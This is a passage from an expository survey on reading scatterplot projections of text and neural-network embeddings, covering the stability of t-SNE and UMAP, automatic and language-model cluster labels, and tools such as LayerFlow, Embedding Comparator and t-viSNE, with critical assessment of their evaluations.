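Another large study, *A Large-Scale Sensitivity Analysis on Latent Embeddings and Dimensionality Reductions* (Atzberger, Cech and colleagues, 2024), tested stability on text. The researchers made 38,941 scatterplots of newsgroup posts, song lyrics and school-subject texts, in which each dot is a document. They combined six ways of turning documents into vectors, from plain word counts to the language model BERT, with four projection methods: t-SNE, UMAP, MDS and self-organising maps, which place documents on a grid. They compared 42,817 pairs of plots that differed in only one respect.

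Across runs with different random seeds, t-SNE was by far the best at keeping the same neighbours together. UMAP was the most consistent in its overall arrangement, with t-SNE second. In MDS plots, neighbourhoods could be very different depending on the seed.

t-SNE was again the most stable when the settings changed, contrary to its reputation, and perplexity affected it most. But the comparison with UMAP is not quite fair, because the researchers compared consecutive values on a list and the steps were larger for UMAP. For example, UMAP's number of neighbours went from 50 to 100 to 200, while perplexity rose by 10 at a time.

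The researchers randomly raised or lowered the word counts in the data and checked whether the plots changed by a similar amount. If neighbourhoods in the altered data were 80% similar to the originals, a plot that stayed 100% the same was penalised as much as one that was 60% similar. BERT combined with t-SNE did best. Plots based on LDA, which describes each document as a mixture of topics, reflected the changes poorly. This was probably because LDA found almost the same topics before and after, so the change was lost before the plot was drawn and the plot looked stable.

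These results only partly agree with earlier ones. McInnes and colleagues aligned plots of subsamples with a plot of the full data and found UMAP significantly more stable than t-SNE. They used one dataset of cell measurements and compared the positions of all the dots. That is closer to measuring the overall arrangement, where UMAP also did well on text. Hasan and colleagues found larger changes in distance with UMAP. Differences in software may also matter, since some versions of t-SNE use little randomness. An analyst is better off testing their own data than relying on a method's reputation.

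The study's measures are also unaffected by rotation, so two plots could count as identical even if one was upside down. Atzberger and colleagues acknowledge that readers would notice the rotation and have to work out where everything had gone. A tool can spare them much of that effort by aligning each new plot to the previous one before showing it. A user study would need to test whether people then judge the remaining differences correctly. The researchers plan one but have not yet done it.

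## Can automatic labels and written summaries make interpretation less subjective?

Suppose the phone cluster for "cell" appears in every run and is also present in the original vectors. Readers may still disagree about whether meaning or grammar grouped those uses. Software can suggest an explanation by naming the property that most points in the cluster share, by finding what distinguishes the cluster from everything else, or by having a language model describe it.

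Without automatic labels or summaries, people find explanations even where there is little to explain. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) collected sets of the ten sentences that most strongly activated a single neuron in BERT. Two annotators looked for a pattern in each of these sets and in random sets, without knowing which were random. Both found a pattern in 20 of the 25 neuron sets, and only one did in another 2. Of the 29 random sets, both found a pattern in 4 and only one did in another 11, so more than half seemed to have a pattern to at least one annotator.

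### The most common property

In LayerFlow, Sevastjanova and colleagues label each cluster with its most common feature. Their software first annotates every word with properties such as its part of speech, its grammatical category and whether it belongs to a name. It then counts these features and recurring phrases in the two words on either side of each use of a word in the cluster, and displays the most frequent one. For example, one cluster of uses of "strike" got a label about hunger strikes.

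A coloured bar beside the label shows its "certainty". If the label applies to $n$ points in the cluster and $N$ points in the whole plot, and the cluster has $c$ points, then

$$\text{certainty} = \left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^2 \times \left(\frac{n}{c}\right)^2$$

Suppose that a plot contains 40 nouns and that 16 of them are in a cluster of 20 words. The certainty of the label "noun" is

$$\left(\frac{16}{40}\right)^2 \times \left(\frac{16}{20}\right)^2 = 0.4^2 \times 0.8^2 \approx 0.10$$

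The value is low even though 80% of the cluster is nouns, because most of the nouns are outside it. Squaring doesn't change which label scores highest, but it makes middling scores look worse. Without the squares, the result would be 0.32.

The certainty also depends on how the program divides the points into clusters. A single cluster of all 40 nouns has a certainty of 1, but if the program splits them into two clusters of 20 with no other words in them, each has a certainty of only 0.25. LayerFlow chooses the number of clusters by their silhouette score, and another rule could divide the same data differently. It does cluster and label the dots and the original vectors separately, so an analyst can check whether a label depends on the projection.

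The certainty formula ignores how common the property is in the plot as a whole, so a certainty of 0.10 does not mean that there is a 10% chance that the explanation is right. In the cluster, 80% of the words are nouns, and the label "noun" gets a certainty of 0.10 whether nouns make up 80% of a 50-word plot or 4% of a 1,000-word plot. In the smaller plot, the label does not distinguish the cluster from the rest of the plot. In the larger one, the cluster has 20 times the overall share of nouns.

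Two competing labels can also both have a certainty of 1. If "cell" came directly before another noun whenever it referred to a phone, and never otherwise, "phone" and "noun modifier" would fit the cluster equally well. The score could not show which property had led the network to place those uses close together.

Such a program can only name properties that somebody has annotated. Sevastjanova and her co-authors acknowledge that lists of these properties are incomplete, and that language models may capture aspects of language that people don't anticipate. If the real reason for a cluster is missing from the list, the program still displays the most frequent property that is on it. *ConceptX* (2022) describes a compromise in which software labels the clusters that match annotated linguistic properties and people label the rest.

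### What distinguishes a cluster from the rest

Contrastive analysis compares a cluster with the other points. Marcílio-Jr, Eler and Garcia (2021), in *Contrastive analysis for scatterplot-based representations of dimensionality reduction*, calculate a t-score for each feature:

$$t = \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{in}} - \bar{x}_{\text{out}}}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_{\text{in}}^2}{n_{\text{in}}} + \dfrac{s_{\text{out}}^2}{n_{\text{out}}}}}$$

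Here $\bar{x}$ is the feature's average, $s^2$ its variance and $n$ the number of points, inside and outside the cluster. The score is far from zero when the averages differ by much more than random variation would explain. The program sorts the features by the absolute value of their scores, largest first.

This separates the two noun examples. If each noun has the value 1 and all other words have the value 0, both averages in the plot of 50 words are 0.80, so $t=0$. In the plot of 1,000 words, the averages are 0.80 and 0.02, and $t$ is about 8.4.

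Marcílio-Jr and his co-authors tried the method on 310 people described by six measurements of the pelvis and lower spine. For patients with spondylolisthesis, a condition in which one vertebra slides over another, the degree of slippage was one of the two most distinctive features, as a doctor would expect. Embeddings are harder to explain because their dimensions have no names. An analyst would learn little from a high average on dimension 412, so contrastive analysis of text usually needs readable features, such as the words in each sentence.

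The explanation also depends on what the rest of the plot contains. In a plot of uses of "cell", almost any word about telephones would distinguish the phone cluster, but in a plot of all kinds of telephones, "mobile" would be more distinctive. An analyst may therefore want to compare two particular clusters, which the same tool allows. In *Visual Exploration of Relationships and Structure in Low-Dimensional Embeddings*, Eckelt, Hinterreiter and colleagues also show how two groups differ, but they use charts instead of a label, so the analyst has to decide which difference matters.

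A high t-score is not evidence that a cluster is real, because the cluster's points may have been grouped for having similar values. Suppose an analyst takes 1,000 values from a single bell-shaped distribution and splits them at the average. There is no gap between the halves, yet comparing them gives a $t$ of about 42. According to standard tables, a difference this large would almost never arise by chance, but those tables apply only if the analyst chose the groups without looking at the values. If someone mistook UMAP's false patches for clusters, contrastive analysis could easily produce a convincing explanation for each one.

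### Automatic labels in interactive viewers

Contrast between words is also a fast way to label large plots. Ren, Hohman and Moritz (2025), in *A Scalable Approach to Clustering Embedding Projections*, describe a method that works as follows:

1. Estimate how densely the dots cover each pixel of the plot.
2. Move uphill from each pixel to a peak in density, and group the pixels that reach the same peak.
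3. Merge groups whose peaks barely stand out from their neighbours, and cut away the sparse edges.
4. Label each remaining region with words that are frequent in its texts and rarer elsewhere.

*Embedding Atlas* (Ren, Hohman and colleagues, 2025) presents a free viewer that finds and labels clusters. A user can load a file of wine reviews and see a labelled plot without preparing the data. Finding the clusters took about a tenth of a second, even with 1.28 million points. Labelling 250 clusters in a collection of 200,000 chatbot conversations took about 36 seconds.

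The method clusters the dots in the plot instead of the original vectors. Ren, Hohman and Moritz do this partly for speed and partly because clusters from the original space can overlap in the plot, which confuses readers, whereas clusters of dots match what people see. They acknowledge that the clusters of dots do not faithfully represent the original clusters. In the six-point plot from the earlier sections, a tool like this could label C, D, E and F as phone uses, although C is a prison use.

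### What a language model sees before it writes a label

Lists of distinctive words can be hard to understand. *Using language models to label clusters of scientific documents* (Murray, Ni and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a plant biology cluster whose keywords include "abscisic acid", "hypocotyl elongation" and "tertiary structure". A language model given the cluster's keywords, journals and paper titles produced the label "Plant Abscisic Acid Regulation and Dormancy Mechanisms".

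Other researchers have applied language models to different kinds of data. Buchmüller, Collaris and colleagues (2026), in *LangLasso*, let a user draw a loop around dots in a UMAP plot and read a description of them. Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Concepts*, label clusters of tokens (words or parts of words) according to how a language model represents them internally. In all three cases, the labelling model usually works from a small selection of evidence:

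| Items in the cluster | What the labelling model receives | What it writes |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers | 12 distinctive terms, the three most common journals and the titles of three highly cited papers | A short label |
| Rows of a data table | A description of the data, plus summary statistics, a 20% sample or all the rows | Under 200 words, including three to five key points |
| Tokens | Up to 20 frequent tokens, the beginnings of up to four sentences and the ten most frequently predicted next tokens | A label of two to six words |

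The evidence for papers and tables partly shows how a cluster differs from the rest of the data, because the terms are distinctive and the model also receives data about the rows outside the loop. The evidence for tokens comes only from the cluster, so it can't show whether the label would fit other clusters just as well.

Automatic labels can change depending on which evidence the prompt includes. When Murray and colleagues supplied only the titles of highly cited papers, the labels changed more than with any other reduced prompt, and more of them were vague. In one cancer cluster, for instance, the most cited papers lacked the heart-related terms that were common in the rest of the cluster.

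Buchmüller and colleagues got their most reliable descriptions by calculating statistics first and giving those to the model, GPT-5-mini. In a dataset of bank customers, one selected cluster had an average balance of €781, against €1,612 for everyone else. The descriptions based on statistics included both figures in all three trials. Those based on a 20% sample used vaguer language, and one omitted the balance. For two of the four datasets, the full data was too long for the model to accept.

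The labels also depend on the instructions given to the model. Specht and colleagues told the model to prefer specific labels and, for late layers, to give more weight to predicted next tokens. The instruction for late layers could by itself have made them look different, so the researchers compared layers by type of cluster using a separate prompt that left out the layer's depth.

Another risk is prompting a model to name a pattern whether or not there is one. Specht and colleagues asked what the tokens had in common. In *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (2024), the model is asked whether there is any common relation, but is then asked to summarize the most prominent one. People saw patterns in random sentences without such encouragement, and a language model may well do the same. The annotators in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* (2022) first judged whether a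 cluster was meaningful, and could answer "no" or "don't know". A labelling model could be given the same options.

### Do the written labels fit their clusters?

Murray and colleagues tested their labels with a multiple-choice quiz. Annotators saw a cluster's main journals and the titles of three of its papers, then chose its label from four options. Across 200 clusters in four fields, they chose correctly 83% of the time with labels written by a language model and 86.5% of the time with lists of keywords, compared with 25% expected from guessing. The annotators reported that choosing between written labels took less time than choosing between keyword lists.

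The quiz was not very demanding, however. The annotators were among the paper's authors. The wrong options came from randomly chosen clusters in the same field, so many of them were probably easy to rule out. The annotators also saw the same journals and titles that the model had used to write the label. If three unrepresentative papers had led the model to write a misleading label, the label would still have matched those papers and passed.

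Two annotators labeled the same 50 questions about plant biology, choosing from only four options, and agreed on 38 of them (76%).

A fluent description can also hide that a cluster is a mixture. Buchmüller and colleagues selected a group of penguins that belonged to several species. None of their three kinds of evidence led the model to identify the mixture, although it mentioned "broad variability" and "morphological diversity". A reader could take these phrases to describe one varied species. The researchers did not run a user study, but they name "misleading fluency" as one of the main risks.

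Labels also give an incomplete picture of the data. Specht and colleagues found clusters that covered only 45% of the tokens in the median case, and the rest had no label. They call their labels hypotheses for inspection and do not use them to form or compare clusters.

Some clusters matched between two versions of a model had very different labels, such as "Name beginnings" and "Equality symbols", but this does not prove that either label was wrong. The measure of mismatch between clusters is also low for two small clusters that share no tokens, because most tokens lie outside both.

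### Why consistent labels may still be wrong

A language model can give a team a shared vocabulary when analysts would otherwise describe the same cluster in different words. *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* (2025) compares human and automatic labels for 500 clusters of program code, and reports that the automatic labels were often more consistent and expressive. But a model can consistently make the same mistake, and analysts who all read its label may agree on an explanation that none of them would have reached alone.

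A label could influence readers much as an earlier plot did in the anchoring experiments, although those experiments did not test labels. Someone who has just read "mobile phone" may notice sentences that fit the label and pay less attention to their grammar. Embedding Atlas leaves a user study for future work, and neither it nor LangLasso provides evidence that labels help people interpret clusters more accurately, or even agree more.

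### Checking labels with examples and counterexamples

One remedy is to show random members of a cluster beside its label. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) does this for 12 clusters from language models, with 30 examples of each, and marks which examples fit the label. More than 90% fit in seven of the clusters, and less than 75% in only one, which the researchers had picked for its varied tokens. Thirty examples give only a rough estimate. If 27 fit, the true share for the whole cluster could plausibly be from about 73% to 98%.

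The exceptions can help improve a label. In a cluster labelled as months and seasons, the exceptions included years and the word "date", so a broader label about dates might have fitted better.

Choosing the examples at random matters. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-4.1 had to identify which of five sentences came from a different cluster than the other four. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. GPT-4.1 succeeded about 94% of the time when the four sentences came from the centre of their cluster. When the four were random members, it succeeded 77% of the time if the fifth sentence came from a random cluster and 72% if it came from the nearest one.

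Examples from the center of a cluster can make it look more coherent than it is. The "cell" study sampled only the core of each cluster, and the word's senses may be more mixed near the edges.

Readers cannot tell that a label is too broad by looking only at examples from inside the cluster. The label "English words" would fit every use of "cell" in a cluster, but it would also fit everything outside it. Readers can spot this problem by looking at counterexamples from neighbouring clusters, which are more informative than sentences about unrelated subjects.

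An explanation should also hold for new data. The Quora questions that most activated one BERT neuron were about the meaning of songs. For the same neuron, the top Wikipedia sentences were about events on particular dates, and the top sentences from novels were about people taking objects out of pockets and bags. Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average of 2.5 patterns per neuron across four collections of text, and recommend testing explanations on several datasets. They studied neurons rather than clusters in a plot, but a cluster label based on one collection of text could also fail to hold for another.

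For "cell", the most useful new sentences are those where meaning and grammar predict different results. In "my cell is ringing", the word means a phone but stands alone as a noun. In "the cell door", it refers to a prison but modifies another noun. If the original vector for the first is close to the phone uses and the vector for the second is close to the prison uses, meaning is the better explanation. The opposite result would favour grammar, and a mixed result across many such sentences would suggest that both contribute.

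## What happens when these aids are combined in tools for studying neural networks?

LayerFlow, the tool with the cluster labels and certainty bars described in the previous section, puts several of these aids on one screen. An analyst can use it to follow a word through BERT, a 2018 language model, and check each scatterplot against the original embeddings.

### One scatterplot per layer

LayerFlow makes a scatterplot for each layer of BERT, showing the embedding of each use of a chosen word as a dot. The plots are side by side, and lines join the dots that represent the same use. Pointing at a dot shows the sentence it comes from, and selecting a group of dots highlights the same uses in every layer.

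An earlier version bundled the lines from each cluster, but bundling can suggest connections that don't exist. Sevastjanova and colleagues therefore made the lines wide and translucent, so that uses that move together merge into a broad band and a use that leaves its group appears as a separate strand. The program also shifts whole clusters up or down to keep the bands from overlapping, which the researchers acknowledge distorts the distances between clusters. This matters little for UMAP, whose long distances are unreliable anyway, but a wide gap in a PCA plot no longer guarantees a wide gap in the original space.

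The projection method affects how much the embeddings seem to change between layers. LayerFlow offers PCA, UMAP and Aligned UMAP, a version of UMAP that penalises movement from one plot to the next. This penalty partly explains the smooth bands in Aligned UMAP. PCA has no such penalty, and if it runs on each layer separately, an axis can flip even when the embeddings have not changed. Crossing bands are therefore weak evidence that a word's embeddings have been reorganised.

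### An aid for each kind of uncertainty

Sevastjanova and her co-authors assign the aids to transformation, representation and interpretation uncertainty. In the six-point example, where the plot puts the prison use C beyond the phone uses D, E and F, they would show the following:

| Uncertainty | Aid | What the analyst would see |
|---|---|---|
| Transformation | Hulls around the original clusters | The hull of A, B and C stretches across the plot and covers D, E and F |
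| Transformation | Distance matrices | Two blocks of three points in the original space, but blocks of two and four in the plot |
| Representation | Colours for errors | C has the worst score |
| Representation | Lines to original neighbours | A long line joins C to B |
| Interpretation | Cluster labels | "Phone" for C, D, E and F, with a certainty of 0.56 |

A hull is the smallest polygon without dents that encloses all the dots in a cluster. One misplaced dot can stretch it across the plot, which the researchers consider a useful prompt to look more closely. But a reader could also assume that every dot inside the hull belongs to the cluster, when D, E and F do not.

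A distance matrix has one row and one column for each point, and the colour of each cell shows how far apart two points are. The program sorts similar points next to each other, so clusters appear as dark squares along the diagonal. The original matrix uses the distances from before the points were reduced to two dimensions, so it can reveal clusters that the plot has merged. It also takes up a lot of space, since a matrix for 150 uses has 22,500 cells and one for all 7,500 uses of the word "cell" would have more than 56 million.

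The matrix for the plot has another problem because LayerFlow, according to the paper, uses cosine distance for the dots as well as for the original vectors. Dots at (1, 1) and (10, 10) lie in the same direction from the origin (0, 0), so their cosine distance is 0, although a reader would see them as far apart. Straight-line distance would match what the reader sees. Cosine distance also depends on the origin, which has no meaning in a UMAP plot, so shifting the whole picture could change which dots count as a cluster.

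The hulls around original clusters, their labels and two of the error scores all use the same clustering of the original vectors, so a poor clustering affects them all. The neighbour lines and the values in the original matrix don't depend on it, which makes them a better check. The program picks the clustering variant with the best silhouette score for each layer, so a sudden change in the error colours between layers may come from a switch to another variant.

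### Two error rates that count the same mistakes

LayerFlow offers eight existing quality metrics and two new ones, the false positive rate and the false negative rate. The new ones are meant to be fairer to dots at the edge of a cluster, which may be closer to a neighbouring cluster than to the far side of their own. For a point $p$, the calculation works as follows:

1. Find the original cluster that contains $p$. Let $n$ be its size, including $p$.
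2. Join all the dots in the plot into a minimum spanning tree, the network of links that connects every dot with the smallest total length.
3. Starting from $p$, keep adding the dot closest to any dot already collected, until there are $n-1$ besides $p$. This amounts to following the shortest available link in the tree.
4. Compare the collected dots with the other members of the original cluster. A collected dot from outside the cluster is a false positive, and a member that the program did not collect is a false negative.

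In the plot, F is 3 units from E, 4 from C and 5 from D, so its two nearest neighbours are E and C. The tree method collects E first and then D, because D is only 2 units from E. This finds the rest of F's cluster, whereas trustworthiness penalised F for having C nearby.

The false positive rate divides the false positives by the number of points outside the original cluster. The false negative rate divides the false negatives by the number of other points in the cluster. With straight-line distances, the six-point example gives:

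| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collected dots | B, D | A, D | F, E | E, F | D, F | E, D |
| Rest of the original cluster | B, C | A, C | A, B | E, F | D, F | D, E |
| False positives | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| False negatives | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| False positive rate | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| False negative rate | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two counts are always equal. Both sets contain $n-1$ points, so every wrong dot the program collects takes the place of one that belongs there. (The paper's text mentions the $n$ closest points, but its pseudocode collects $n-1$, which is the right number once $p$ is left out of its own cluster.) If $e$ is the number of mistakes of either kind and $N$ the number of points in the plot, then

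$$\text{false positive rate} = \frac{e}{N-n}, \qquad \text{false negative rate} = \frac{e}{n-1}$$

The rates differ only in what they divide by. They can't tell an analyst whether a plot mainly has false neighbours or mainly has missing ones, as trustworthiness and continuity can. What they do reflect is the size of the cluster. Suppose that a plot has 150 dots and that the program makes five mistakes for a given point:

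| Size of the original cluster | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4% | 56% |
| 100 | 10% | 5% |

An analyst would worry more about the large cluster if the dots were coloured by false positive rate, but more about the small one if they were coloured by false negative rate. The problem is worse when clusters are extremely large or small. If 147 of the 150 points form one cluster, three mistakes give a false positive rate of 100% and a false negative rate of 2%. If a point is a cluster of its own, the program has nothing to collect, so it can't make a mistake however badly the plot places that point.

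### "Strike", "cell" and "post"

A computational linguist tried out the tool by exploring three ambiguous words from a collection of about 38,000 English sentences. Each plot had at most about 150 dots.

For "strike", the aids showed that the PCA projection was poor. The linguist drew a line from each dot to its nearest neighbour in the original space, for two middle layers. In the PCA plots, many lines ran between separate clusters, and others crossed long distances within one hull. Aligned UMAP showed three distinct clusters, including one about hunger strikes, and uses of the word that it grouped together tended to be grouped in the original space too. This is unsurprising, since UMAP is designed to keep neighbours together and PCA is not, but the lines showed that the difference was large enough to matter for this word.

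With "cell", the error colours were harder to interpret. In the early layers, Aligned UMAP separated the phone uses from the rest and placed the biology, prison and political senses (a "cell" can be a unit of a political movement) close together. The colours marked this area as lower in quality. However, when the linguist coloured the uses by sense, they saw that the three senses occupied separate patches, and concluded that the clustering algorithm had merged the patches and that this had caused the warning, not an error in the projection.

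The published formulas only partly support this explanation. They don't use clusters in the plot, and if the algorithm had merged the three senses in the original space, uses that lay close together in the plot would have counted as correct. A high rate could instead arise if the original clusters cut across the patches, or if the patches were so close that the tree reached a second patch before it had collected all the dots in the first. In the second case, the colour would correctly indicate that the senses are hard to tell apart by position alone.

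PCA gave low error rates for most of its clusters of "cell". Its first axis separated phones from the other senses, and in layers 2, 4 and 5 its second axis separated biology from prisons. In layers 4 and 5, uses in the phrase "cell block" also split off from the other prison uses, which suggests that meaning is not the only influence on the grouping. Grammar could explain the split, because "cell" modifies another noun in "cell block", but the fixed phrase itself could explain it equally well. The sense colours came from GlossBERT, an automatic labelling tool itself built on BERT, so a match between the colours and the clusters is not fully independent evidence.

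The word "post" had both kinds of problem. False positive rates were high in the first nine layers, while false negative rates were high only in layers 6 to 9. The linguist compared the hulls and the distance matrices and found that almost all the uses were very similar in the early layers. The clustering algorithm had put them into one large cluster with a few outliers, whereas Aligned UMAP had divided them by small differences. When one cluster is that large, a few mistakes are enough to produce a high false positive rate and a low false negative rate, so the way the rates are calculated could by itself explain much of the pattern in the early layers.

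The neighbour lines, which don't use the clustering, still showed a real problem, because many uses were in a different cluster from their nearest original neighbours. This evidence is weaker than it looks for the early layers, where all the uses are about equally similar and a point's nearest neighbour may be only slightly closer than many others. The linguist concluded that it takes several aids to judge whether a projection is at fault.

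The researchers also used the tool to repeat an earlier finding. In BERT's middle layers, uses of "active" before a noun ("active volcano") formed a different group from uses after a verb ("the volcano is active"). The aids supported this apparent separation, as only one or two uses were in a different group from their nearest neighbour in the original embedding space, and the false positive rates were low.

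### How well LayerFlow's evaluation supports it

One linguist worked through the three words after a ten-minute introduction, and three visualisation experts gave feedback in interviews. Nobody used a plain plot for comparison, and no second analyst examined the same words independently. The cases therefore show that the aids can change an analyst's mind, but not how often the change is an improvement or whether two analysts would reach the same conclusion.

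The experts preferred the bands to plain lines for following clusters, but they had trouble naming one aid that was better than the others. The error metrics were among the hardest features to understand, and the experts wanted to see how particular neighbours affected a score. Displaying the spanning tree might help, as the researchers suggest, but the two rates would still count the same mistakes.

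LayerFlow started with all the aids off, and the linguist suggested starting with them all on. This seems sensible because the ProxiViz experiment suggested that analysts may not notice when they need help.

Scale is another limit. A model such as Qwen2.5-32B would need 64 plots in a row, and thousands of dots would make the bands and matrices unreadable. The researchers suggest that the program could summarise the data at several levels of detail and automatically warn users when the original points are difficult to separate.

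### Tools that compare models, settings or runs

Other tools combine similar aids in order to compare whole embedding spaces or projections. Boggust, Carter and Satyanarayan (2019), in *Embedding Comparator*, present a tool for finding the words that two models represent most differently. Chatzimparmpas, Martins and Kerren (2020), in *t-viSNE*, focus on choosing and checking a single t-SNE plot. Together with two tools from earlier sections, they compare as follows:

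| Tool | What the analyst compares | How it helps to reveal distortion | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *embComp* | Two embedding spaces, or one space and its projection | Counts of shared neighbours, and how far the others moved | Use cases |
| Embedding Comparator | Two embedding spaces | Lists of original neighbours | 15 people, compared with a programming notebook |
| *Emblaze* | Several spaces or several projections | Lines to original neighbours | Three experts, no comparison |
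| t-viSNE | t-SNE plots with different settings | Distances, neighbourhoods, density and remaining error | 28 people, compared with another viewer |

*embComp* treats a projection as another embedding space. Its spread measure takes a point's nearest neighbours in one space and finds the worst rank any of them has in the other. In the six-point example, A's two nearest neighbours in the original space are B and C, and C is only fifth in the plot, so A's spread is 5. In the opposite direction, A's two nearest neighbours in the plot are B and D, and D is third in the original space, so the spread is 3. A high value in the first direction points to missing neighbours and a high value in the second to false ones, which can't be told apart from LayerFlow's two rates.

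The same measures can compare two embedding spaces without projecting them. *embComp* compares two sets of embeddings of 1,477 research papers, one made from their abstracts and the other from their full texts. Only 29 papers had the same nearest neighbour in both. A paper on visualising documents was among those that changed most. Its closest neighbours were about high-dimensional data in general in the abstract embeddings, but about text in the full-text embeddings. Two scatterplots side by side would show that many dots had moved, but it would be hard to tell which moves reflected differences between the embeddings and which came from the projection.

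Emblaze shows several spaces one after another in a single animated scatterplot, with lines that trace each point's path. It also suggests groups of points whose neighbours change in similar ways, so analysts don't have to know in advance where to look. One expert used it to compare five UMAP runs of 1,500 image patches from mammograms. A patch labelled as a lesion lay among normal tissue in four of the runs, and the expert concluded that the label was probably wrong and the model right. An analyst who saw only one run could easily have missed this.

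The same expert was encouraged that some groups stayed together in all five runs, and took this as a sign that the model represented those patches similarly. But false patterns can be just as stable, so Emblaze's lines to each point's neighbours in the original embedding space would be a more direct test.

### Faster insights with the Embedding Comparator

Boggust and her co-authors first interviewed 13 people who work with embeddings. Eleven compared the nearest neighbours of particular items, and many worried that they chose these items arbitrarily. Some distrusted t-SNE because they couldn't separate real findings from artefacts. One had stopped using it because an analyst could keep adjusting the plot until it showed what they wanted.

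Their tool therefore uses PCA by default, which gives the same result every time, and calculates which words to show. For each word, it computes the Jaccard similarity between the word's nearest neighbours in the two models. It then shows the words with the least and the most similar neighbours, each with two small plots and lists of the neighbours. Each small plot contains only original neighbours, so other words that the projection places nearby can't mislead the reader.

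In one example, a researcher compared word embeddings before and after training them further on film reviews. The word "generous" had unexpectedly become more negative. The reason was in the reviews, where people wrote that they were being generous in giving a film two stars.

The evaluation asked 15 people to compare embeddings of English from 1800–1810 with embeddings from 1990–2000. Everyone used both the Embedding Comparator and a programming notebook with starter code, and about half began with each. The averages were:

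| | Embedding Comparator | Notebook |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first insight | 1 min 16 s | 8 min 13 s |
| Insights | 10.7 | 4.1 |
| Theories about causes | 1.7 | 0.3 |

All three differences were statistically significant. But the researchers counted any meaningful similarity or difference that a participant pointed out as an "insight", and did not score whether it was correct. Some insights were clearly correct, such as the change in the meaning of "aids" from "help" to the disease, but others, such as theories about how the books were chosen, would need to be checked against the original texts.

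The results also suggest that a shared starting point leads people to more similar findings. In the notebook, nine participants typed in words they expected to have changed, so what they found depended on their own knowledge and interests. With the Embedding Comparator, everyone saw the same sorted lists, and ten of the 15 noted that numbers and religious words had kept their meaning. They agreed partly because the program had pointed them to the same words.

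The study cannot show that the small plots helped, because the notebook lacked both the plots and the sorted lists. One participant wrote a similar measure in the notebook, but it was too slow to use on more than about 40 words. A fairer test of the plots would give both groups the sorted lists but only one group the plots.

### More accurate and more uniform answers with t-viSNE

t-viSNE begins by computing 500 t-SNE plots with different settings and sorting them into 25 groups by Procrustes distance. The analyst sees one plot from each group with its quality scores, and picks the most promising. Seeing 25 different pictures makes it obvious how much the settings matter. However, choosing among them by eye leaves room for the preference for attractive, well-separated clusters described earlier.

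Once the analyst has chosen a plot, the tool displays information that t-SNE computes but normally discards. Colour shows the original density around each point, which the tool derives from the width $\sigma_i$ in the formula for neighbour weights. Dot size shows the error remaining at each point after t-SNE has tried to minimise it. In diabetes data, the colours showed that the most compact groups in the plot were among the sparsest in the original space. Other panels compare distances in the plot with the original distances and show how many neighbours a selected group has kept.

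Chatzimparmpas and colleagues compared t-viSNE with Google's Embedding Projector, a widely known viewer. Two groups of 14 people, matched as far as possible for education and experience, examined a table of measurements from breast tumours. Five of the six tasks produced these answers:

| Question | t-viSNE | Embedding Projector |
|---|---|---|
| Which cluster is denser in the original data? | Most gave the expected answer | Most gave the opposite answer |
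| How well does the plot preserve distances? | Most said well but not perfectly | Answers varied widely |
| How many clusters are there? | Most said two | Most said two, four people said one |
| Which feature affects the clusters' shape least? | All 14 chose the same feature | Answers varied, many did not know |
| What explains the unusual patterns? | Most gave the expected answer | Answers varied, six did not know |

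In the remaining task, which concerned settings, people using t-viSNE found fewer problems with their plot and needed fewer attempts to get a good one. They also rated their tool more helpful in every task. Overall, the groups took about the same time.

On the question about density, most people using the Embedding Projector gave the same wrong answer, because t-SNE had made the denser cluster look sparser. The colours in t-viSNE led most of the other group to the expected answer. This is some of the best evidence that an added display can correct a shared misreading.

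The participants' unanimous answer about features is less impressive because t-viSNE can rank the features in a bar chart, so they could read off the answer instead of judging the plot. The researchers claim only that the answer matches their own analysis and earlier work, not that it is correct.

The comparison also favoured t-viSNE because the researchers based the tasks on known pitfalls of t-SNE that they had designed the tool to address. They acknowledge this as a possible bias. The two groups may also have looked at different t-SNE plots, since each tool produced its own, so some of the difference in results could come from the plots rather than the added displays. The ranking of features relies on named features, which a neural network's embeddings lack.

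### Do recent viewers show distortion?

Recent tools differ in how much they help analysts check a plot for distortion. LayerFlow and TRACE compare the dots with the original vectors, whereas Embedding Atlas clusters and labels only the dots. A new tool can therefore still leave analysts to check for distortion themselves, though these few examples can't establish how often researchers who study current language models check for it.

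Dravilas, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026) built InfoCIR for developers of image search systems that take a picture and a written change to it, such as a photograph of a green apple and the words "a red apple". One of its six panels shows a UMAP plot of the image embeddings. The others show the search results, their most common categories, suggestions for better wording, and which words and image regions influenced the match. None of the panels shows how faithful the projection is. Dravilas and colleagues warn in the paper that readers should not interpret distances or directions in the plot as faithful, but an analyst who only sees the screen may never read that warning.

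The plot also shows altered embeddings. In the original embeddings, images often lie close together because they share an artistic style, so drawings of different animals can overlap. Before running UMAP, the program filters the embeddings in three steps to reduce the influence of style and pull images of the same category together. This makes the plot easier to read, but the search still uses the unfiltered embeddings. If a search returns the wrong animal in the right style, a developer may therefore be unable to see why from the plot, because the filtering has largely removed the influence of style.

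Dravilas and colleagues tested the tool with eight students, who had to reword a search until a particular image appeared among the top three results. Seven succeeded when they had all the panels, compared with three when they had only the search and its results. The average time fell from 277 to 133 seconds. But everyone used the basic version first, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

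The scatterplot probably contributed little. Most participants found the wording suggestions the most useful feature, and they used the plot mainly to see how the system grouped images. One said the plot explained the structure but was too slow to use during the task. The study did not test whether participants understood that structure correctly.
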